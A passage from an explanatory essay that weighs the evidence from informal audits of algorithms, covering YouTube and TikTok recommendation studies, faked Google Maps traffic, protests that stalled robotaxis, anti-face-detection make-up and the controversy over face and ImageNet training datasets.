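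The 71% figure, which Mozilla put under the heading "The algorithm is the problem", doesn't show that recommended videos were worse than others. A YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations drove at least 70% of viewing time, so we would expect recommended videos to attract roughly 70% of the reports even if they were no worse than any others.

The reporting rates are better evidence. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they watched through recommendations and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla calls the first rate 40% higher, though the published figures give about 45%. YouTube may recommend worse videos than its search engine finds. But people may also be more forgiving of videos they chose themselves, and volunteers who had installed a tool for investigating recommendations may have been more willing to report recommended videos. If they were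 45% more likely to report a recommended video than an equally bad one they had searched for, that would explain the whole difference.

If the volunteers met videos that break YouTube's rules as often as other viewers did, they reported perhaps a tenth of them. Research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed about a third of the reports, and from their judgements Mozilla estimated that 12.2% of reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended. Applying that share to the rate at which volunteers reported recommended videos gives about 1.7 videos per 10,000. YouTube estimates that about 17 views in every 10,000 are of videos that break its rules. We don't know how the videos that went unreported differed from those the volunteers reported.

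The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Volunteers in countries where English is not the main language reported 17.5 videos per 10,000, against 11.0 in English-speaking countries. YouTube may well moderate videos in other languages less carefully. But Mozilla acknowledges that people in different cultures may also differ in what they report, and that its volunteers are not typical users.

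### Do YouTube's buttons work?

Mozilla's next study had a much stronger design. YouTube gives viewers several ways to reject a video, such as "Dislike", "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) tested them with 22,722 volunteers. A new version of the extension added a button for rejecting a recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group, except for a control group, where it did nothing.

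The extension recorded the more than 567 million videos that YouTube recommended afterwards. To judge whether YouTube was still recommending the kind of video a volunteer had rejected, researchers rated 40,000 pairs of videos for similarity, according to Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*. They used a machine learning model to extend these ratings to the rest.

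Assigning volunteers to groups at random addresses the main weakness of the 2021 study. Volunteers still chose to join, but they didn't choose which signal their button sent, so unusual tastes in videos would affect every group alike. The most effective option, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations compared with the control group. Removing a video from the viewing history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

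These figures are poor for buttons that are supposed to give people control, but the experiment did find that the controls made a small or moderate difference. Mozilla's summary for the public, *Does this button work?*, nevertheless says "They're right" of people who feel that the controls make no difference to their recommendations at all.

According to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, YouTube replied that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers, and that the study ignored how its systems work. The first point has some merit. Someone who dislikes one cookery video may still want others, but a similarity test would count the next one as a failure. Still, YouTube could have told people plainly what each button did, which would have made it unnecessary to recruit 22,722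 volunteers to find out.

### From Tracking Exposed to AI Forensics

The Italian activist and programmer Claudio Agosti started Tracking Exposed in 2016. Its first tool was a browser extension that copied the posts Facebook placed in volunteers' news feeds, so that people could compare them. *Tracking Exposed Evolution* (Agosti, 2023) describes a plan that began with free software for investigating platforms and went on to training researchers, suing companies and building alternatives. The group later studied YouTube, Pornhub, Amazon and TikTok.

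One of Tracking Exposed's clearest findings came in March 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and TikTok had announced that it was suspending new uploads from Russia. Tracking Exposed compared what accounts could see from inside and outside the country, and found that TikTok had also stopped showing Russian users videos from foreign accounts, including old videos. A small test was enough, as it had been for Edelman's Google searches, because the block applied to everyone in Russia.

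Agosti founded AI Forensics with Marc Faddoul and Salvatore Romano in 2021, according to the organisation. Faddoul had led the audit of conspiracy videos. Tracking Exposed became part of AI Forensics in 2023, and the organisation's *Annual Report 2023* describes a professional group with staff, grants and a programme of policy work.

One of that year's investigations, carried out with Amnesty International, examined TikTok and depression. Amnesty's *Driven into Darkness* (2023) describes automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds and lingered on videos about mental health. After five or six hours, almost half of the videos they saw were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as accounts with no such interest saw. The comparison accounts make this a better test than TheirTube, but a program that dwells on every sad video probably behaves more consistently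 than a real teenager would.

Tracking Exposed was lucky to survive as long as it did, because Facebook's objections ended data donation projects at New York University and the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch in 2021.

### Invented viewers and real ones

A sock puppet shows what YouTube offers to someone who behaves in a certain way, but not how many people behave that way. Suppose a sock puppet starts at a political video and clicks on a random recommendation ten times in a row. If 5% of the recommendations at each step are extreme, it has a 40% chance of reaching an extreme video. If real viewers click on extreme recommendations only a tenth as often, their chance is about 5%, even though the recommender system is the same.

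In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) studied the real browsing histories of a large panel of Americans. They found that people who watched far-right videos often arrived from other websites, and found little sign that recommendations were steadily drawing viewers towards the extremes.

Browsing histories record what people watched on YouTube but not what it recommended to them, so Chen and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension that recorded both in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group of people, most of whom already held hostile views about race or gender. They typically subscribed to those channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such videos to people who did not subscribe.

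Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* combined the two approaches. Real users went to YouTube with their own accounts and viewing histories, but clicked on recommendations according to a fixed rule, such as always taking the second one. Most did not end up at extreme videos, although their recommendations became somewhat narrower and more conservative as they went on.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had bots watch the same videos as a real person, in the same order, to give YouTube the same history. One bot then continued with the person's real choices, while others followed only the recommendations. Any later difference between them came from the person's choices. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person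 had chosen, and the gap was widest for the most partisan viewers.

This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube turns ordinary viewers into extremists in large numbers, and much stronger evidence than a count of what a fictional conservative sees. It does not prove that Chaslot was wrong about 2016, because Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020, after YouTube had changed its recommendations, and Faddoul and colleagues recorded a large change. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people, which matters on a site where viewers watch a billion hours of video a day.

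Sock puppets have their own technical problems. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand examined how an auditor's decisions, such as whether to log in, affect what an audit of YouTube can establish. They found that valid results were harder to get than people might expect, and that each precaution took extra resources. Informal audits usually lack the resources for many of these precautions.

Newer audits have looked for less dramatic faults than radicalisation. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, describes four investigations in *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2024) in which YouTube recommended many videos unrelated to the test accounts' interests. Some contained health misinformation or featured the misogynist influencer Andrew Tate. Mozilla's volunteers had already noticed something similar. In cases where they shared their previous viewing, 43% of the recommendations they regretted were unrelated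 to it. The theory that YouTube leads people step by step from mild videos to extreme ones doesn't explain these cases.

For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran sock puppet accounts during the campaign, training some on Democratic videos and others on Republican ones. The Republican accounts then received more videos that matched their training than the Democratic accounts did, while the Democratic accounts received more from the opposing side. No real voter behaves like a sock puppet, but the comparison is still evidence about TikTok's recommendations.

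*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) complicates the reassuring findings about YouTube. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned real American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues and began following conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was off. If YouTube's recommendations affect subscriptions in the same way, a study that treats subscriptions as the viewer's own choice will underestimate the recommender system's effect.

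## What did tests staged in the street show about maps, driverless cars and cameras?

While the tests of YouTube and TikTok took place on screens, other artists and activists have staged tests in the street, using a handcart, a few kilos of salt and some traffic cones. The cart and the cones changed what real systems did, but the salt didn't because the car it encircled wasn't driving itself, although museum descriptions suggest that it was.

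### A traffic jam without cars

Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the movements of people's phones. For *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 phones in a handcart through Berlin, passing Google's offices, and filmed the result. The map showed a traffic jam, although he and his cart were the only traffic there.

In Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), Weckert says the idea came from a May Day demonstration about three years earlier. Google Maps showed a huge jam around him, but he couldn't see a single car. He spent more than a year gathering phones, borrowed from friends or rented for a day. Each had its own SIM card and Google account, and he set them all to navigate.

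The video alone can't rule out a fake, as 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* pointed out at the time. The best evidence that the jam was real is Google's reply, because the company had good reason to dispute the video if it thought the jam was impossible. Instead, it said it loved creative uses of its maps, "whether via car or cart or camel", and that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon".

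Nobody outside Google can check much more than that. Weckert has kept the date secret in case Google punishes the owners of the borrowed accounts, which makes it harder to match the video to any record of traffic. Android Authority reports that other people repeated the trick, one of them with only 20 phones, but doesn't name them.

The jam was also hard to sustain. According to 9to5Google, Weckert told a German newspaper that the cart had to keep moving, often up and down the same street, and that the map returned to normal when one car using Google Maps drove past. He presents the work as a way of sending drivers down other streets, which is possible, but there is no evidence that it diverted anyone. On a busy road, passing cars would probably have corrected the map.

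Researchers had already faked traffic by other means. In March 2013 Tobias Jeske, a doctoral student in Hamburg, told a security conference that hackers could falsify Google's traffic data, according to GoAuto's *Watch out for the traffic jam hackers* (2013). In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014) used 15 simulated drivers to create a false jam on their university campus in Haifa on Waze, a navigation app that Google owns. Waze then recommended a different route. Neither the simulated cars nor Weckert's cart had any effect when standing still.

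Ben Sinai and colleagues suggested that Waze could check each driver's location against the mobile network. They warned that an attacker could still get round this by taking many SIM cards to the location, which is almost exactly what Weckert did with his cart six years later.

The most thorough study was by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*. They found that one slow simulated car could create a jam on Waze if no real users were nearby, and got the same result on 18 more roads in five American states and British Columbia. They worked on empty roads in the small hours and stopped if a real user came near. To find out what would happen on a road with other drivers, they sent slow and fast simulated cars past the same spot together and worked out how Waze combined the speeds:

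estimated speed = (*M* × speed of the larger group + *m* × average speed of all the cars) ÷ (*M* + *m*)

Here *M* is the number of cars in the larger group and *m* the number in the smaller one. If three cars pass at 10 mph and one at 30 mph, the ordinary average is 15 mph, but the formula gives 11.25 mph because it gives more weight to the larger group.

Weckert's jam doesn't fit this formula. With 99 phones moving at 3 mph and one car at 30 mph, the estimate would still be about 3 mph, and the street would have stayed red. Google Maps must have combined its data differently from Waze, or given the phones in the cart very little weight. Wang and colleagues had found that their false Waze jams did not appear on Google Maps, although false accident reports did. Weckert's test therefore provided some information about Google Maps that the Waze studies had not, but he recorded too little for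 anyone to work out the rule.

The jam Weckert saw on May Day may be the more useful finding, since nobody at the demonstration was trying to fool Google. A map that shows a crowd as a queue of cars could be wrong about any street with a march or a festival.

### A salt circle on Mount Parnassus

James Bridle made *Autonomous Trap 001* in March 2017. In a parking area near Mount Parnassus in Greece, Bridle poured two rings of salt around a car, a broken line outside and a solid line inside. Under the rules for road markings, a driver may cross such a pair of lines from the broken side but not from the solid side. A self-driving car that obeyed the markings could enter the circle but not leave it.

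In the video, the car barely moves once it is inside the circle. According to ZKM's *Autonomous Trap 001*, a German museum's description of the photograph, the car "cannot leave the circle without breaking its own programming". Bridle built a self-driving car, according to Science Gallery London's *AUTONOMOUS TRAP 001*.

"The car in the video is not autonomous," Bridle said in We Make Money Not Art's *Interview with James Bridle about human deskilling and machine understanding* (2017). Bridle had fitted an ordinary car with cameras and sensors and driven it around for days to collect examples for a neural network, a program that learns from data. The network learned to match speed and steering to the road ahead. Bridle said the software could keep to a lane and react to other vehicles in a very limited way, but added, "[I] certainly would not put my life in its hands". VICE's *Meet the Artist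 Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars* also quotes Bridle as saying, "I don't actually have a self-driving car, unfortunately".

The museums had little excuse for the confusion, because both interviews date from 2017 and Bridle's page for *Autonomous Trap 001* (2017) calls the work a performance. But Bridle contributed to the confusion by saying, earlier in the VICE interview, that the circle was "being used to arrest an autonomous vehicle".

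*Autonomous Trap 001* illustrates a possible failure very well, because anyone who has learned to drive can understand the trap at once. But no machine responded to the salt, so the work isn't an informal audit. Bridle compared the trap to an adversarial example, an input that someone designs to fool a machine learning system, but the trap would have to fool such a system to count as one.

Bridle could have tested whether the salt circle would stop the software by giving it video from inside the circle, recording its speed and steering outputs, and repeating the process with the salt swept up. The result would have applied only to Bridle's own program, and commercial cars might have behaved differently. Bridle did make prints showing that the network treated the road's edges and white lines as the most significant parts of a road scene. That is some evidence that markings mattered to the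 program, but not that a ring of them would stop it. Bridle said it was "an open question" whether the makers of commercial cars had trained them to obey such markings.

### Cones on robotaxis

Bridle told VICE that taxi drivers of the future might chalk lines on side streets to stop the self-driving cars taking their jobs. In 2023 protesters from Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars, used traffic cones to stop driverless cars in San Francisco. They targeted robotaxis run by Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors.

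KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), a story by the American public broadcaster NPR, describes two masked people running up to an empty robotaxi and putting a cone on its bonnet. The car's orange lights flash and it does not move. A reporter for Mission Local (2023) spent an evening with four members of the group, who stopped three cars, including at least one from each company. On their best night that week they stopped about ten. They tried to avoid cars carrying passengers, but dark windows made passengers hard to see, and one attempt ended when a woman inside a Waymo swore at them.

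The cone protest is much better evidence than the salt circle, because the cars were in service, they came from two companies, and reporters watched them stop. It is less clear what the cars did wrong. A human driver would also stop if somebody put a cone on the bonnet, but would then get out and remove it. The protest showed that a cone could put a robotaxi out of action until somebody came to remove it, which the activists said could take as little as ten minutes.

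The protest did not show why the cars stopped. Mission Local said they treated a cone as a sign of an emergency. Waymo said this was incorrect and called the protest vandalism, but neither Waymo nor Cruise would tell NPR's reporter the right explanation. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student who had studied open-source driving software, told the reporter that developers make such programs extremely cautious, so ordinary objects can cause sudden stops. That is plausible, but Wan had not worked with Waymo's or Cruise's software.

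San Francisco officials already knew that robotaxis stopped where they shouldn't, and had complained to the state in January about them blocking traffic, months before the cones went viral. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, a presentation by the city's fire, police and transport officials, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) counted almost 600 reported incidents since driverless service began. The fire department had filed about 50 reports of interference that year, covering cars that blocked fire stations or drove into emergency scenes. The officials asked for cars to get better at recognising caution tape, cones and wires, among other improvements.

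Safe Street Rebel had also catalogued hundreds of blunders and near misses that didn't involve cones. "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are," an organiser told NPR. The catalogue was probably more useful as evidence than the cones, since it recorded what the cars did without interference. But the cones made people laugh, and one of the group's posts drew about 4.6 million views within days.

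The group wanted to influence the California Public Utilities Commission, which was due to vote in July on whether the companies could expand. The commission voted in August, by three to one, to let both companies carry paying passengers throughout the city at any hour.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) approved Waymo because the company's application was complete, its passenger safety plan was reasonable, and its driverless cars in California had not been in any collision that caused an injury. The commission called the city's reports of blocked streets and emergency scenes concerning, but said "these anecdotes do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change the result.

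The commission had a point, because six hundred reports don't give a rate without the distance the cars drove, and the city had acknowledged in January that most of the incidents it had documented did not involve Waymo. But the city couldn't calculate a rate because the companies would not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, and the state did not require them to. After approving the expansion, the commission admitted that its reporting rules might be inadequate and promised to improve them.

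Better evidence, such as a careful study of unexpected stops, might not have changed the vote any more than the city's list of incidents did. The commission's 2020 rules set no performance standard for permits. An applicant needed approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and an adequate safety plan, and Waymo had both.

Cruise lost its permits for driverless cars less than three months later, but not because of the protest. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that the company's cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to KQED (2023), the suspension followed a collision on 2 October that seriously hurt a pedestrian, and Cruise had not disclosed all the details.

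Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little effect on its fleet, but also warned that obstructing its cars could cause congestion for residents. San Francisco's transport agency shared the group's worries about stalled robotaxis but refused to endorse any action that would stall more of them. The agency was right to be uneasy, because a stopped car can block a fire engine whether a protester stopped it or it stopped by itself.

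### Performing for cameras

From 1996, the Surveillance Camera Players staged plays in front of New York's security cameras, including a version of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Guards and police repeatedly confronted the performers. No software interpreted the pictures, so the performances tested how people reacted to someone behaving oddly in front of a camera.

For *CV Dazzle* (2010), Adam Harvey designed hairstyles and make-up to stop a program from detecting a face, and named them after the dazzle patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War. The designs targeted the Viola–Jones detector, a program widely used at the time, which searched an image for the arrangement of light and dark areas typical of a face. They showed that a person could easily recognise a face that the program missed.

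A system usually has to detect a face before it can recognise whose it is. *CV Dazzle* tested only detection, and only by one kind of program. Newer detectors use neural networks trained on large numbers of faces, and Harvey has acknowledged that the 2010 designs do not work against them. Someone who copied the make-up today might be easily detected by a camera, and witnesses might be more likely to remember them because of it.

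Harvey had to disguise a face to make a detector miss it. Buolamwini's white mask demonstration revealed a more serious error, because that detector did not work for someone who wanted it to.

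## How did artists expose the photographs used to train face and image recognition?

The face detectors that defeated Adam Harvey's *CV Dazzle* were trained on large collections of photographs. In a later project, MegaPixels (since renamed Exposing.ai), Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace investigated where such photographs came from and who used them. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen's ImageNet Roulette showed people the labels that a program trained on the ImageNet dataset gave them. Both works became widely known in 2019, and several datasets went offline that year. MegaPixels deserves a good deal of credit for this, but ImageNet Roulette deserves much less because the ImageNet team had started addressing problems in the dataset a year before.

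### Following the citations

In February 2019 Jillian York, an American digital rights activist, received a text from her friend Harvey, who had found her in a dataset of 3,500 people that a contractor had compiled for a US intelligence research agency. It held nearly a dozen pictures of her, including stills from YouTube videos of her talks and two photographs a friend had taken at closed meetings. York had known nothing about it, according to *Who's using your face?* (2019), a *Financial Times* investigation that drew on Harvey's work and was reprinted in *The Irish Times*.

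By then Harvey had collected more than 300 face datasets and found about 5,000 academic papers that cited them. Researchers who build a dataset usually describe it in a paper, and those who use it are supposed to cite that paper, so much of the trail was already public. Harvey's *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)* (2021), a page from the project, covers a collection of faces that Microsoft published in 2016. The work went roughly like this:

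1. Harvey and LaPlace established where the pictures had come from and what the dataset's terms allowed.
2. They took a list of papers citing the dataset from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research.
3. They checked which of those papers had actually used the pictures.
4. They looked up where the authors worked and put the institutions on a map.

The third step matters because counting citations alone can more than double a dataset's apparent use. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, read 275 papers that cited another of the project's datasets or something derived from it, and found that only 114 had used the data.

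Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M dataset contained about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, which Microsoft had copied from the web without asking them. Its terms allowed only non-commercial research. Harvey and LaPlace confirmed that more than 100 papers used it. Its users included IBM, Hitachi, the Chinese surveillance company SenseTime and a university that the Chinese military controls. These papers don't prove that anyone broke the terms, because a company can publish research without selling anything, but they do show that Microsoft either didn't know or couldn't control who used the pictures.

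Microsoft had also distributed a list of a million names, about 900,000 of them without pictures, and encouraged researchers to find the missing faces online. Some reports confused this list with the dataset of pictures. The *Financial Times* named the writer Shoshana Zuboff and the journalists Kim Zetter and Adrian Chen as people in the dataset, but Harvey lists all three without any pictures, so Microsoft had given out only their names. The dataset did include 104 pictures of the film-maker Laura Poitras and 220 of the artist Ai Weiwei.

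Counting papers gives a minimum number of users, because a company that trains a product without publishing leaves no citation. It can also mislead about who the main users are. For Duke MTMC, a dataset of video from Duke University in North Carolina, Harvey and LaPlace verified 143 citations from China, 47.8% of the world total, against 57 from the United States. But China might produce a similar share of all research on tracking pedestrians, in which case the figure would be little evidence of particular interest in this dataset. A company's paper also shows only that the company tested its software on the footage, and it may have trained the product it sold to the police on something else.

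### Three datasets come down

The *Financial Times* first reported on Microsoft's links with the Chinese military university on 10 April 2019, using Harvey's data, and published a longer investigation later that month. Duke took down its dataset's website on 25 April. Microsoft's site disappeared in April or May (Harvey gives both months). In June the newspaper reported that both were gone, along with a Stanford dataset called Brainwash. The Irish Times reprinted that article as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set* (2019).

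| Dataset | Contents | Reason the institution gave |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | About 10 million pictures from the web | The "research challenge" was over, and the employee who ran the site had left |
| Duke MTMC | 85 minutes of video from each of eight campus cameras, showing about 2,000 people | The researchers had departed from the plan that the university's ethics board approved |
| Brainwash | Footage from a webcam in a San Francisco café | An author of a study that used it had asked for its removal |

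Duke's explanation is the best evidence that the publicity worked. A university spokesman said that media reports had led the ethics board to investigate, according to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019). The board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only on request, but the researchers had filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website.

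Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised in a letter to the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle (*Video analysis research at Duke*, 2019). He said he had put up posters at every entrance to the area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, and that nobody had asked. He also said he had never worked on facial recognition. That is a fair correction, because other researchers mostly used the footage for re-identification, which means matching a pedestrian seen by one camera with the same person seen by another.

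Microsoft's explanation is harder to believe. Peng and colleagues point out that the end of a contest is not a common reason to delete its data. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, guessed that the company's lawyers had become worried about European privacy law, though Microsoft said it knew of no such problem. The company had not decided that the pictures were unfit for use, since its researchers published a paper using them again in November 2019 and released a smaller version of the dataset.

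Publicity didn't always get a dataset removed permanently. By June the University of Colorado had only temporarily withdrawn a dataset of its students, and a dataset of pedestrians in Oxford was still online, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down* (2019).

### What ImageNet Roulette did

ImageNet is a dataset of about 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford introduced it in 2009, and it did much to make modern image recognition possible. They took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists began in the 1980s. They entered each word into image search engines and paid workers on Mechanical Turk to confirm which results matched it.

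This method worked well for objects such as apples but badly for people, because WordNet contains insults and the search engines returned pictures for them. Crawford and Paglen's essay *Excavating AI* (2019), which accompanied their work, describes a woman in a bikini labelled "slattern", a young man drinking beer labelled "alcoholic" and a child in sunglasses labelled "failure".

For ImageNet Roulette, the artists trained a classifier only on the pictures of people and their labels. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, a face detector passed any faces it found to the classifier. The website returned the photograph with a box round each face and a label beside it. If the detector found no face, the classifier labelled the whole picture.

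Because it was trained in this way, the program could describe a person only with the 2,395 words it had, which ranged from "slattern" to "Uzbek". In *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, Barber (2019) reports that it labelled him a nobody, "a person of no influence". Other people fared worse, including a Black user who wrote that the program gave him only labels for his race, some of them offensive, whatever picture he tried.

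Like the complaints about hotel scores, these posts can't be used to estimate an error rate, since people are much more likely to share a slur than a label like "face", which the program also gave. They are also poor evidence about companies' products, because researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean a smaller version with 1,000 categories, which the team had picked for an annual contest. Only three of those categories describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

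Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that researchers typically used ImageNet to recognise objects, and they call their own classifier an experiment. Some press coverage was less careful. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, wrote that "ImageNet technology" had classified the users, although the artists had built the classifier themselves. Ruiz also blamed the prejudices of the low-paid workers, who chose which pictures matched a word but not the words themselves.

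The full dataset had been public for about ten years. Paglen's strongest criticism, which he made to Barber, was that the people building such collections "seem to have had no idea what's in them".

### Did the artwork remove 600,000 pictures?

On 17 September 2019, while ImageNet Roulette was spreading on Twitter, ImageNet's team announced that it would remove 600,040 pictures of people. The headline on Ruiz's article said that this came "after art project reveals its racist bias". That is true of the order in which the public heard about the two things, but the team's work had begun much earlier:

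- **1 September 2018:** The team starts a funded project on fairness in ImageNet.
- **January 2019:** It closes downloads of the full dataset, leaving only the contest version.
- **August 2019:** It submits a paper on the offensive labels for peer review.
- **12 September 2019:** Crawford and Paglen's exhibition *Training Humans* opens in Milan.
- **17 September 2019:** The team announces the removal.
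- **27 September 2019:** The artists take ImageNet Roulette offline, saying that it has "achieved its aims".

The artwork therefore didn't cause the study, and the pictures the team promised to remove had been unavailable from its website for eight months. Crawford and Paglen knew about the closure and describe in their essay how pictures of people began disappearing from ImageNet that January.

The artwork may well have affected when the team explained why it had closed the downloads. The team had initially given the public no reason. Chris Dulhanty, a graduate student studying bias in ImageNet, asked for the data, got no answer, and assumed the old website had technical trouble. The explanation came five days after the exhibition opened, while the paper was still awaiting review. In it, Yang and colleagues said they had "initiated, conceptualized, and executed" the work "solely" by themselves,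 which seems to be a reply to someone.

Crawford and Paglen may also have influenced the ImageNet team earlier, or the team may have influenced them. They thank Olga Russakovsky, a member of the team, among the people who helped them over the years with feedback, technical support or conversation. But neither side has said what they discussed or when.

The team's own study, *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), went further than the announcement. Twelve graduate students went through the 2,832 labels for people and flagged 1,593 that were offensive or that could cause offence if misapplied, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation. The 600,040 pictures under those labels made up 51% of the pictures in ImageNet's "person" categories.

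Many of the remaining words had a different fault, in that they described things a photograph cannot show, such as being a philanthropist. Search engines and workers had both favoured the most distinctive results, so the pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Yang and colleagues asked workers to rate how easily each word brought a picture to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the median was 2.36. They recommended keeping 158 of the 2,832 labels.

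Crawford and Paglen had made the same complaint about words such as "debtor" and "snob", but drew a more radical conclusion. In their view, deleting the worst words cannot fix the dataset, because deciding what a picture of a person means is political even when the labels are polite. Yang and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a "safe" label is only one that isn't offensive in itself, and that it may still be wrong to guess it from someone's appearance. The two groups disagree about whether any labels for people are worth keeping. A label such as "swimmer" could help a program watch for people in trouble in the water, a reasonable use that involves no judgement of anyone's character.

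When the revised dataset came out, ImageNet (2021) reported removing 2,702 labels. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, put the number at 2,674 and found that more than a million pictures had been removed, well over the 600,000 reported in headlines. They write that the revision followed "academic criticism and public debate", and give Crawford and Paglen's essay as the first example. The revised dataset did come out after that criticism and debate, but work on it had begun earlier, and Crawford is not a neutral source because she co-wrote both the paper and the essay.

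### The copies

"You can't make a data set disappear," Harvey told the *Financial Times* in June 2019. A copy of MS-Celeb-1M had just appeared on a file-sharing site, and people had downloaded it 44 times by 10 June. That October, a face recognition contest with prize money from the Chinese company Huawei offered a version of the data set to all entrants.

Peng and colleagues analysed 946 papers to measure the effect of the withdrawals, although 400 of these concerned Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older dataset that had not been withdrawn. Among the rest, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and Duke MTMC or its derivatives 73 times. The team had sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset, so the true totals for that year were probably around 270 and 370. Some of those researchers may have started their work before the withdrawals, but it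 is unlikely that all of them did.

Most of this use was through datasets and models derived from the originals. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original Duke footage, but two datasets made from it were still available. For MS-Celeb-1M they found the original, five derived datasets and 20 online collections of pre-trained models, which are programs that have already learned from the pictures. People can use such a model without seeing the faces. Only three of the 21 collections that the researchers examined repeated the rule against commercial use in Microsoft's licence.

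Withdrawing a dataset can still work if it persuades people to stop using it, as retracting a scientific paper is supposed to do. But Microsoft and Duke gave researchers little reason to stop. Microsoft left a web page of filler text, and Duke's web address stopped working. Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper, where researchers abroad were unlikely to see it. In a separate post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers that had used the Duke data after its removal, many of them published at the field's most prestigious conferences.

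ImageNet's revision was not widely adopted either. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models in a popular library of ready-made image recognition programs. One was trained on the revised 2021 dataset, 24 on the 2011 version, which ImageNet no longer distributes, and 38 on unofficial versions from Google or Microsoft. The other two were trained on a cut-down version from another group.

Only one of the 65 models used the revised dataset, but developers had trained 45 of them before it existed, so the fairer figure is one in 20. Those 20 models belong to only five families, each probably the work of one team that chose its data once. It would therefore be more accurate to say that one team in five switched, which is still poor. Teams may have kept the old data to compare their results with earlier ones. This is a respectable scientific reason, and it means that an old dataset can stay in use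 for a very long time.

Luccioni and Crawford did not test whether any of these models applies insulting labels to people. Developers often retrain such models for other tasks, which may remove the old labels altogether. Luccioni and Crawford also found that the revised dataset still contained 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories under other labels. Some of the changes were harmless, such as "songstress" to "singer", but pictures from "cover girl" were now labeled "G-string".

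Paglen was unhappy about the disappearances that the press credited to him. He told Barber that ImageNet was "a historically important database", and that taking it offline made its biases harder to study while copies stayed in circulation. He was right on both points, and the survey of 65 models supports him. But keeping the images public for research also means displaying people's faces under insulting labels, which is a lot to ask of them. The essay doesn't explain how researchers might get access without causing further harm.

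### The women on the gallery wall

*Training Humans* also displayed more than a hundred pictures from JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. The psychologist Michael Lyons and two colleagues had made the set in 1996 with volunteers at Kyushu University. Nobody asked the researchers or the women for permission to exhibit the pictures. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) objected that Crawford and Paglen had used people's images without consent, as they accused others of doing.

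In one respect JAFFE was a worse case than ImageNet. The women in JAFFE had agreed to the use of their photographs only for non-commercial scientific research, a condition stated in the dataset's terms, whereas the people pictured in ImageNet had never agreed to any use. According to Lyons, the Fondazione Prada, which hosted the exhibition, replied in a letter that the show was non-commercial scientific research. But visitors paid for tickets, the museum shop sold a catalogue with the women's faces in it, and a second show took place at Maxim's in Paris during a Prada event with a Michelin-starred chef.

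Crawford also defended the exhibition in an interview by saying that anyone who recognised their own face in it could have it removed. A woman in Japan would have had to learn about the exhibition in Milan before she could ask. Lyons himself did not notice how far visitors' and photographers' pictures of the display had spread until August 2020, after the exhibition had closed. One picture that clearly showed a JAFFE volunteer's face was for sale on Getty Images. The volunteer was "shocked and dismayed" when Lyons told her, and it took him several days to get the picture taken down.

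The artists had alternatives to showing recognisable faces. They covered the faces of people from ImageNet in their essay, and Harvey shrank the portraits on his website until nobody could recognise them. Harvey was less careful with names. He offered a downloadable list of 798 journalists in MS-Celeb-1M, though Microsoft had already published the names.
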